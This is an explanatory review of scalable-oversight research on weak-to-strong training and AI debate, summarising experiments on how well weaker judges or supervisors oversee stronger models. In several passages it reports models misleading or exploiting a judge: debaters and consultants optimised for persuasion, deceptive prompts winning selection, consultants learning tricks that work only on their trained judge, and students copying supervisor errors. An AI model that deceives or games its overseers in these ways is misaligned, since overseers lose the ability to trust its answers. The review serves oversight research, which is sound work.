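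Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also takes into account how confident the models are.

The researchers used the confidence loss to train students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks. The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. When the researchers controlled for those differences, the correlation weakened to −0.35, but similarity still helped to predict the gain.

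Before training, the students scored 75.1% on average and their supervisors 79.2%, so the students plausibly had something to learn from them. Training on weak labels raised the students' average to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% after training on correct labels. These averages give a PGR of about 46%.

To separate teaching from elicitation, Goel and colleagues compared the supervisor with a student trained on correct labels and looked at the test questions that only one of them got right. The weakly trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the correctly trained student got right. The supervisor could not have taught it those answers, so this is good evidence of elicitation. The weakly trained student also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, which the researchers attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. Some of those answers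 could have another cause, since two training runs of the same model do not make exactly the same mistakes.

A student that combined all the knowledge in both models would score 89.2% on average, about three points above the usual strong ceiling. This is another reason PGR can exceed 100%.

As supervisors and students both become more capable, they may have less to teach each other, and this source of improvement may shrink. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, then compared models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. However, the study compared models of similar ability, so it does not show that a weak model's errors are becoming more like a much stronger model's.

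Similar mistakes are also a problem when models judge other models. Across nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%.

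### Imitation and pretraining leakage

A student can fit its supervisor's labels by giving its own best answer or by predicting what the supervisor would say. Both work when the supervisor is right, but only prediction fits the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues cite Eliciting Latent Knowledge (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2022) for the concern that a student may learn to predict its supervisor. The report calls a model that predicts what a person would say a "human simulator". Such a model could repeat human mistakes without intending to deceive.

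The original experiments may have made this problem look smaller than it is. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they should be good at predicting what people will say. They are trained much less on predicting a small model's mistakes. A future student might therefore imitate a human supervisor more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's judgment to every question, in a sentence saying that the writer thinks the answer is correct or incorrect. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating what it read. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% in ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Few real tasks make imitation so easy, but the experiment shows that a strong student can have the relevant knowledge and still learn to copy.

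Pretraining could also have made elicitation too easy. Many of the language tasks resemble text on the internet, and questions like those in SciQ very probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form. That data may also have included correct answers written by people. If a future model learns things that no person knows, no one will have stated them in its pretraining data, and they may be harder to elicit.

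The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO was partly a reply to this objection. The DINO models had seen no labels in pretraining, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. PGR was still roughly 40% to 60%, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model never saw expressed as answers.

That answers the narrower worry about leaked labels, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because people can easily name the objects in the images. The experiment supports elicitation, but it doesn't support the rising trend, because PGR was lower for the stronger student.

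### Predictions for a very large gap

The theories make different predictions about what happens if the supervisor stays the same while the student becomes much stronger.

Under the misfit bound, how much a stronger student improves on its supervisor depends on what the student can represent, not only on the size of the gap between them. A student that can represent the truth but none of the supervisor's errors can become almost perfect. If it can also represent the errors, it may fit the supervisor's labels exactly and gain nothing.

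The account based on similar examples predicts trouble when the supervisor is wrong about a whole category of questions. A stronger student may notice more connections between examples, but those connections help only if they lead to correct labels. The theorem also requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time within each category. Failure to meet this requirement could help explain the falling trend on chess, if weak supervisors rarely solved puzzles that resembled the hard ones.

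For students without useful pretrained weights, the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved depends only on the supervisor's error. Making the student larger eventually stops helping, and a supervisor that is barely better than chance cannot produce a good student. Pretrained students have no such limit. If a pretrained student can already do the task, even poor labels might be enough to indicate which task is wanted.

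Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that the supervisor would contribute less as the gap between it and the student widens, since there would be fewer questions that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. Any further improvement would have to come mostly from elicitation.

If the concern about imitation is correct, the trend could reverse once students become good enough at predicting their supervisor, and larger students would then copy more of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw no reversal in models up to GPT-4. Researchers could look for one in newer models by tracking how often students agree with their supervisors' mistakes, preferably with human supervisors.

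## Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Debaters give the judge reasons for their answers, whereas the student in weak-to-strong training never explains its answers to the supervisor. A stronger debater could therefore inform the judge more effectively or mislead it more effectively. Khan and colleagues tested which effect was larger in experiments with model judges, run in December 2023 and January 2024. They used a hidden-text setting, in which only the debaters can read the source text.

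### The experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. The right answer was therefore clear from the full story but hard to find quickly. The wrong answer was the one that readers had picked as the best decoy.

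In each round, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They were prompted to make an opening case, then criticise the opponent's case, then reply to the criticism of their own. A consultant could write twice as many words per round as a debater, so that the judge would read about the same amount either way. Length mattered because GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge, tended to prefer longer arguments. Model judges also tended to favour answers in a certain position, so they read every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

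A program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters, and as unverified otherwise. With the first set of instructions, the judge believed both kinds equally. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions until the judge gave unverified quotations less weight.

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters and consultants used best-of-16 selection.

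| What the judge had to go on | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% |
| Consultancy | 54% |
| Debate | 76% |
| The story itself | 92.5% |

Without help, the judge did no better than guessing, so it had not remembered the stories from its training. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between an unaided judge and one that had read the story. These figures come from only 47 questions, so the debate result has a standard error of about six points. On a set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every judge.

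Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, found the same ordering when it ran the published code on 40 questions without best-of-N selection. GPT-4-Turbo was right 40% of the time without help and 82.5% of the time after a debate. It was right 97.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5% when a consultant argued for the wrong one, which averages to 65%. Fleming's table gives this average as 57.5%, which does not match its own rows. All of Fleming's debaters had the same strength, so the replication supports the finding that debate helps but does not test whether results improve as debaters grow stronger.

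### The advantage of arguing the right answer

To test the trend, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They made some of them stronger with best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 candidate arguments for each one used. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story scored each candidate with a placeholder reply from the opponent after it. The debater used the argument that made this scorer most confident in the debater's answer.

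Other debaters used critique and refinement. A second model, which could read the story, wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft. A scorer picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to revise its argument. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N worked better.

The 20 debaters then played a tournament. Each met four opponents on 291 questions and argued both sides of every question, so no debater gained from defending easier answers. Khan and colleagues set the basic version of Claude 2.1 at an Elo rating of zero. Averaged over three judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 rated −60. That difference means GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between the two.

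Next, they used the answer key to give each debater two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating.

The size of the advantage determines how often the judge is right when a model debates a copy of itself. One copy has the right answer and the other has the wrong one, so the Elo formula gives

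judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

where A is the model's rating on the correct side minus its rating on the wrong side. Here are three invented debaters:

| Debater | Rating on correct side | Rating on wrong side | A | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Strong, with a larger advantage | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |
| Strong, with the same advantage | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |

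The last debater would usually beat the weak one, but it would not help the judge any more than the weak one, because it has improved equally at defending right and wrong answers. More persuasive debaters improve the verdicts only if their extra skill helps the correct side more, as it did in the real tournament.

Khan and colleagues confirmed this by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. The trend was also upward with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater strength.

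*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that the relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy was ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4 level. Much of the overall slope may come from the difference between weaker models and GPT-4-Turbo.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar relationship by changing the debaters' instructions instead of the models. The researchers started with 35 short prompts that told a Qwen 2.5 model how to argue, for example with logic, flattery or lies. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the less persuasive half and had a model write variations on the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89.

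That figure probably overstates the strength of the relationship. The test had only ten questions, and the researchers deliberately kept some bad prompts, such as one telling the debater to be incoherent. Including very bad debaters widens the range of ratings, which tends to raise the correlation. The correlation does not show that accuracy keeps rising among good debaters.

### Why persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate

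In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make the consultants more persuasive. The consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than at defending right ones.

Accuracy in consultancy is the average of two things:

judge accuracy = ½ × (share of correct consultants believed + share of incorrect consultants disbelieved)

Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 85% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 45% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is (85 + 55) / 2, or 70%. If a more persuasive consultant raises those figures to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to (95 + 25) / 2, or 60%. The first figure could rise by at most 15 points, while the second could rise by up to 55.

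Some of the fall follows from arithmetic alone. Let *w* be the share of all consultants that the judge believes. Half of them are defending wrong answers, so once *w* is above one half,

judge accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w

According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in the original experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy with them therefore could not have exceeded 60%. A consultant that always convinced the judge would reduce accuracy to 50%.

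In a debate, the judge must reject one side to accept the other, so two copies of a model can't both win more often. If both become more persuasive by the same amount, the judge's accuracy stays the same, but it rises if the copy defending the correct answer improves more. In consultancy, where the model has no opponent, the same general increase in persuasiveness makes the judge accept more wrong answers.

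The judge can also compare the arguments for each answer. Khan later gave the example of the square root of 3. A model can write a plausible argument that the number is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either argument after reading only that one, but has to choose between them after reading both.

When Khan and colleagues took the most common of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same transcript, accuracy rose by four points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random mistakes, so the judge's remaining mistakes in consultancy were apparently systematic.

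Khan and colleagues suggested another reason for the fall. Because the models had already been trained on human feedback, they argued well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which left best-of-N more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers. This explanation depends on the models' earlier training, whereas the arithmetical limit applies to any consultant the judge believes too often.

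Judges differ in how much a persuasive consultant affects them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about Covid and climate change. GPT-4o became much less accurate when a consultant confidently defended a wrong claim. Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker judge, was swayed equally by strong and weak consultants. Both judges were more stable in debates.

Elasky and colleagues questioned the use of consultants with assigned answers, and so did *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The post argues that even an untrustworthy model could choose its own side, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Khan disagreed that this would be as robust as ordinary consultancy. The falling trend applies to consultants who defend a wrong answer half the time, and can't be used to predict what happens when a model usually knows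 the right answer and is free to give it.

### Training debaters by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues trained a model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates over QuALITY stories, rather than only selecting arguments. An earlier Anthropic project, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had trained Claude with reinforcement learning for single-round debates, but according to Arnesen and colleagues it did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

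Without special training, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though only half of them were right. The researchers first fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and its stated confidence more reliable.

They then trained the debater in several steps:

1. The model learned the format from transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models.
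2. It debated a copy of itself over two rounds. Whenever its turn came, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge read each finished version and stated how confident it was in the model's answer. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence across the versions that contained it.
4. Training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech of each pair. The researchers then repeated the process with new debates.

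The training method, a variant of direct preference optimisation, did not use the answer key. The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the trained debater, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). But the gain is small for such a large increase in persuasiveness, so most of the new skill must have helped both sides about equally.

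Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge accepted the starting version's answer 36% of the time and the final version's about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell, and the better judge may explain the difference. When a judge accepts no more than half of all consultants, more persuasive consultants do not necessarily lower its accuracy.

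To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues added two other forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argued for each answer, the judge scored them separately, and the researchers combined the scores. In double consultancy, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

| Procedure | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
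|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point difference between single consultancy and debate came from letting judges hear and compare a case for each answer. The chance to reply to an opponent can account for at most two points. Judges were as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's argument, as after two. Similarly, the model judges of Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became noticeably worse with more.

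The opponent helped the judge mainly by supplying the evidence for the other answer. The debaters hardly seem to have helped by exposing each other's mistakes, though that is the usual case for debate.

Training models against an opponent also helped. In a single round, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, since both consist of two independent speeches. Yet in the second half of training, judges were more accurate with models trained for debate than with models trained for consultancy. The difference was significant at every checkpoint except the final consultancy one.

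The two kinds of training also changed quoting in different ways. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version did. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters' win rates under the judge they had trained against and under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge they had trained against.

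### What the checked quotations contribute

If the story supports the right answer better than the wrong one, skill at finding passages helps a debater more when it argues for the right answer. This would explain why the correct-side advantage grew. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and that GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than the weaker models did.

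They also tested the effect of the quotations, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. When debaters could argue but not quote, judge accuracy fell, because the debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When debaters could only quote, accuracy was much higher than when they could do both. The judge therefore learned more from the quotations than from the debaters' arguments, which on balance helped the wrong side.

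These tests used debaters of a single strength, so they do not show whether accuracy would still rise with persuasiveness if no one checked the quotations. It might not, because, as Khan and colleagues pointed out, a debater could then make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. A more persuasive debater might then mislead the judge more often.

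A genuine quotation can also mislead. In one debate published by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters disagreed about why a family was travelling together. One said the family were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets, and quoted a character's plan to have many children. The other said they wanted to make money, and quoted the grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars. A checker can confirm that both quotations are in the story, but the judge still has to work out what they prove without reading the rest.

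Few real disputes come with a short, complete source and a program that can search it. Khan and colleagues expected that debates in other fields would need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also warned that a stronger model may have knowledge that it cannot cite or that no tool can easily check.

### How much the debaters optimised against the judge

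Best-of-16 is mild optimisation. GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving beyond 16 samples, but this may be because the researchers also made its outputs more random at 32. The experiment therefore probably covers only the early, rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

The model that judged the debates also selected the arguments. When GPT-4-Base selected them instead and GPT-4-Turbo judged, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill. At this level of selection, choosing arguments the judge rated highly seems to have improved the arguments more than it exploited the judge's weaknesses. However, GPT-4-Base was also a poor scorer, with a strong bias toward one answer position, which may account for some of the difference.

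The debaters' honesty training may have helped too. Models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when their prompts told them not to. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side tips on deception, judge accuracy went up because the debater would often admit that its answer was wrong. They reduced the problem by choosing prompts with high Elo ratings, since a debater that concedes loses. Any remaining reluctance to defend wrong answers would still add to the correct side's advantage. Khan and colleagues said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

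In a 100-question run by Reedi and colleagues, prompts based on rational argument were the most persuasive for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. This was an early sign of what more selection might favour. It does not mean that the judge became less accurate, because a debater with a deceptive prompt argues for right answers as well as wrong ones. The researchers still advised against optimising for persuasion alone. Full reinforcement learning against a judge applies much stronger optimisation pressure than any of these methods.

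### Supplying evidence and helping with reasoning

The overseer in these experiments lacked information rather than ability. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo judged debaters that were no more capable than itself, and most of them were based on weaker models. It needed them to quote the relevant parts of a text it couldn't see. An overseer of a much more capable model may have the whole text and still be unable to understand it.

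When the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged GPT-4-Turbo, the debaters could reason better than the judge and could also read the story. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts. But the judge mainly needed to know what the story said, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from help with reasoning and how much from the evidence the debaters supplied.

Hiding the text also leaves the most room for improvement. A judge that starts at 48% accuracy can gain from almost any relevant fact, while debaters can talk a judge that already answers well out of a correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues cite two 2022 experiments in which people judged debates about QuALITY stories with limited time to look at the text. Debate did not make those judges more accurate.

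Later work has mostly confirmed that the benefit depends on the setting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies. Its results were clearer for reading questions than for other tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and also distinguish the gains with hidden texts from the inconsistent results without them.

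Khan and colleagues tried debates without a hidden text before they turned to QuALITY, and found no general benefit. Valentine, one of the team, did not consider this strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these experiments and had not trained the models. Valentine thought hidden information was a good substitute at the time for a real difference in ability, and proposed a harder test for later, in which GPT-5 debaters and a GPT-4 judge would all see the same information and the questions would be ones that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4.

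## Debates about problems the judge can see

When the judge can see the whole problem, it needs the debaters' help only with reasoning. In experiments since 2024, stronger debaters have helped much less here than when the judge could not see a text, and some judges have gained nothing from debate.

### Debate against the judge's own answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, published by Google DeepMind in July 2024, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three of the sets only the debaters could read an article, as in the experiment of Khan and colleagues. Five sets gave the judge the same information as the debaters and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, grade-school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth used questions with images.

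Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, with best-of-4 selection, and four models judged. The judges also answered the questions without any help. When the debaters had an article to quote from, debate beat the unaided judge for every model except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the five sets with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
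| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

The researchers thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters. The meaningful test was therefore with the two judges of intermediate strength, and only one of them gained from debate. With four comparisons, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence.

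Debate did beat consultancy on these questions, but the team itself considered consultancy with assigned answers a weak baseline.

They therefore also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the five sets with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge believed the model about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about five to one, losing one point of accuracy on the right answers cancelled a gain of about five points on the wrong ones. The two effects roughly balanced for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate than with consultancy.

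### Persuasiveness without a hidden text

The DeepMind team also repeated the test in which Khan and colleagues found the favourable trend. Five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4, each wrote a single opening argument. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings, and the researchers computed Elo ratings from the verdicts.

On the reading questions, debaters with higher ratings again led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating. That would explain why judge accuracy barely rose.

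The researchers suggested that a judge relies less on the debaters when it can read the problem itself. The debaters' ratings were also closer together on these questions, which fits this explanation. But the main judge was at least as capable as every debater, so the test provides little evidence about wide capability gaps. The results were similar with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge.

A month later, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) ran a small follow-up on grade-school mathematics, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated wrong answers with false proofs for 100 problems. Seven models debated in a single round and four judged, with models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

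This may be partly because the Elo ratings measured more than skill. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with a larger Llama 2 model. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, while neither Llama judge did. If a debater can gain rating points by writing in a style that the judge's family of models prefers, a higher rating does not necessarily lead to more accurate verdicts.

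The judges' own mistakes were another obstacle. The DeepMind team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error. The debater defending the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this criticism. The judge got the 12 debates about common misconceptions wrong for more varied reasons, and half of those debates had ambiguous questions.

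### When a critic helps

By 2026, much more capable models were available as judges. Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores. The one for correct solutions is

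F1 for correct solutions = 2 × correct ones approved / (2 × correct ones approved + incorrect ones approved + correct ones rejected)

The score for incorrect solutions is calculated the same way, but it counts incorrect solutions rejected instead of correct solutions approved. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time, but it scores 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the correct solutions and rejects 16 of the 26 incorrect ones is right 86% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.80. Macro-F1 can therefore change much more than accuracy.

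Elasky and colleagues used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
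| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so they give the range as 7 to 16 points. The last two changes were not significant, but the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

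Where debate helped, the gain came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate, and the judge rejected no correct solutions.

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs gained. It was about 9 points for the larger Qwen pair, which gained, and 13 points for the smaller Qwen pair, which did not. Elasky and colleagues instead propose that the critic must give the judge a "usable advantage", which has two parts:

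- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution.
- The judge must check what the critic says, for example by tracing the program on the critic's test case, and not just summarise it.

Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained, and neither held for the other two. The smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge at classifying solutions, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge.

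One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposed program accepted totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the program on the examples in the problem statement, found that it handled them correctly and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge then worked through its own three-node tree and got a total of 5. The program had accepted a smaller total for three nodes, so the judge rejected it.

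The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero, and the critic correctly said that zero was the problem. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The researchers measured this behaviour by having Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that gained from debate checked at least 88% of the time in both procedures. No one had compared these labels with human ones, and Claude Opus was also reviewing a pair of Opus models. Still, the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to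 explain.

If the explanation is right, a capability gap between critic and judge can help, because a stronger critic is better at spotting wrong solutions and a judge that can check its objections can do nearly as well. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. But a judge that cannot check the objections gains nothing, however good the critic is.

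The floor applies to the ability to check a solution rather than to find one. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained 14 points from debate. A puzzle can be hard to solve even when it is easy to confirm that a particular square in the answer breaks the rule.

There are only five pairs, though, and they do not form a single curve because both models change between pairs. The tasks also differ, since two of the three successful pairs worked on puzzles and both unsuccessful pairs worked on code. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

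### Checking or following the critic

A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), casts some doubt on the second condition. It compares the judges' verdicts in debates where the critic was right with those where it was wrong. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, which had gained from debate, recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, recall fell from 90% to 56%.

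The judge that supposedly checked the critic's claims was therefore misled at least as badly as the judge that did not check them. Some of the fall is to be expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which are also harder for the judge. But the researchers concluded that much of the benefit probably came from the critic's better classification, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

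The same update added three sets of competition mathematics problems. The macro-F1 scores show why the choice of baseline matters:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

With the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well when it read the solution without any arguments. Debate came out ahead because hearing the proposer defend its answer in consultancy made the judge worse. With the larger Qwen pair, debate also beat reading the solution alone, by about 5 points. The smaller Qwen judge did best when it saw no arguments.

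A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours debate, because a judge that approves too often, as judges tend to do in consultancy, loses points even if it guesses at random. For the larger Qwen pair on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could account for about 1 point of the 14-point improvement. Accuracy on the same problems rose by 7.6 points, so the improvement was real but smaller than it appears from macro-F1.

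The commenter also called the procedure a "scaffolded grader", since the critic can agree and has no incentive to mislead the judge. The results are therefore limited evidence about models that argue to win. This setup may also explain why following the critic worked so well.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals changed few verdicts in the pairs that gained, although Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds helped a weakened judge during training. Using a second consultant instead of the critic did not give the same benefit. On code, it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. A second consultant had provided most of debate's advantage in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, where it always argued for the other answer. Here the second consultant defended its own solution,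 which gave the judge no reason to doubt the first one.

### Changing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of the capability gap. They kept the larger Qwen pair's debate transcripts on code and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
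| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |

Debate raised the weaker judge's score over consultancy by about four times as much as it raised the stronger judge's. The gain was larger because the weaker judge did much worse in consultancy, not because it scored higher in debate than the stronger judge. In this test, debate kept the wider gap between debaters and judge from lowering the judge's score, which is a weaker result than the rising trend that Khan and colleagues reported.

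The judge's instructions explain part of the difference. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. This seems to have led the smaller judge to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case it rejected a correct program for an error that the preceding line of code prevented. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose to 0.774, while its debate score hardly changed. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler instructions, partly because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

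None of the experiments in this series kept the judge fixed while making the critic progressively stronger. The DeepMind team and Panickssery and colleagues varied the debaters in that way and found little or no trend, but their judges were much weaker than those of 2026. It is therefore still a prediction that a capable judge would keep improving along with its critic.

### Letting the stronger models agree first

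If weak judges cannot settle a dispute between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative procedure for this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models give different answers to a question. In each round, they identify the point that causes their disagreement, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

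The researchers used two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. They took questions from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems and kept only those that one model in a pair had answered correctly and the other had not.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
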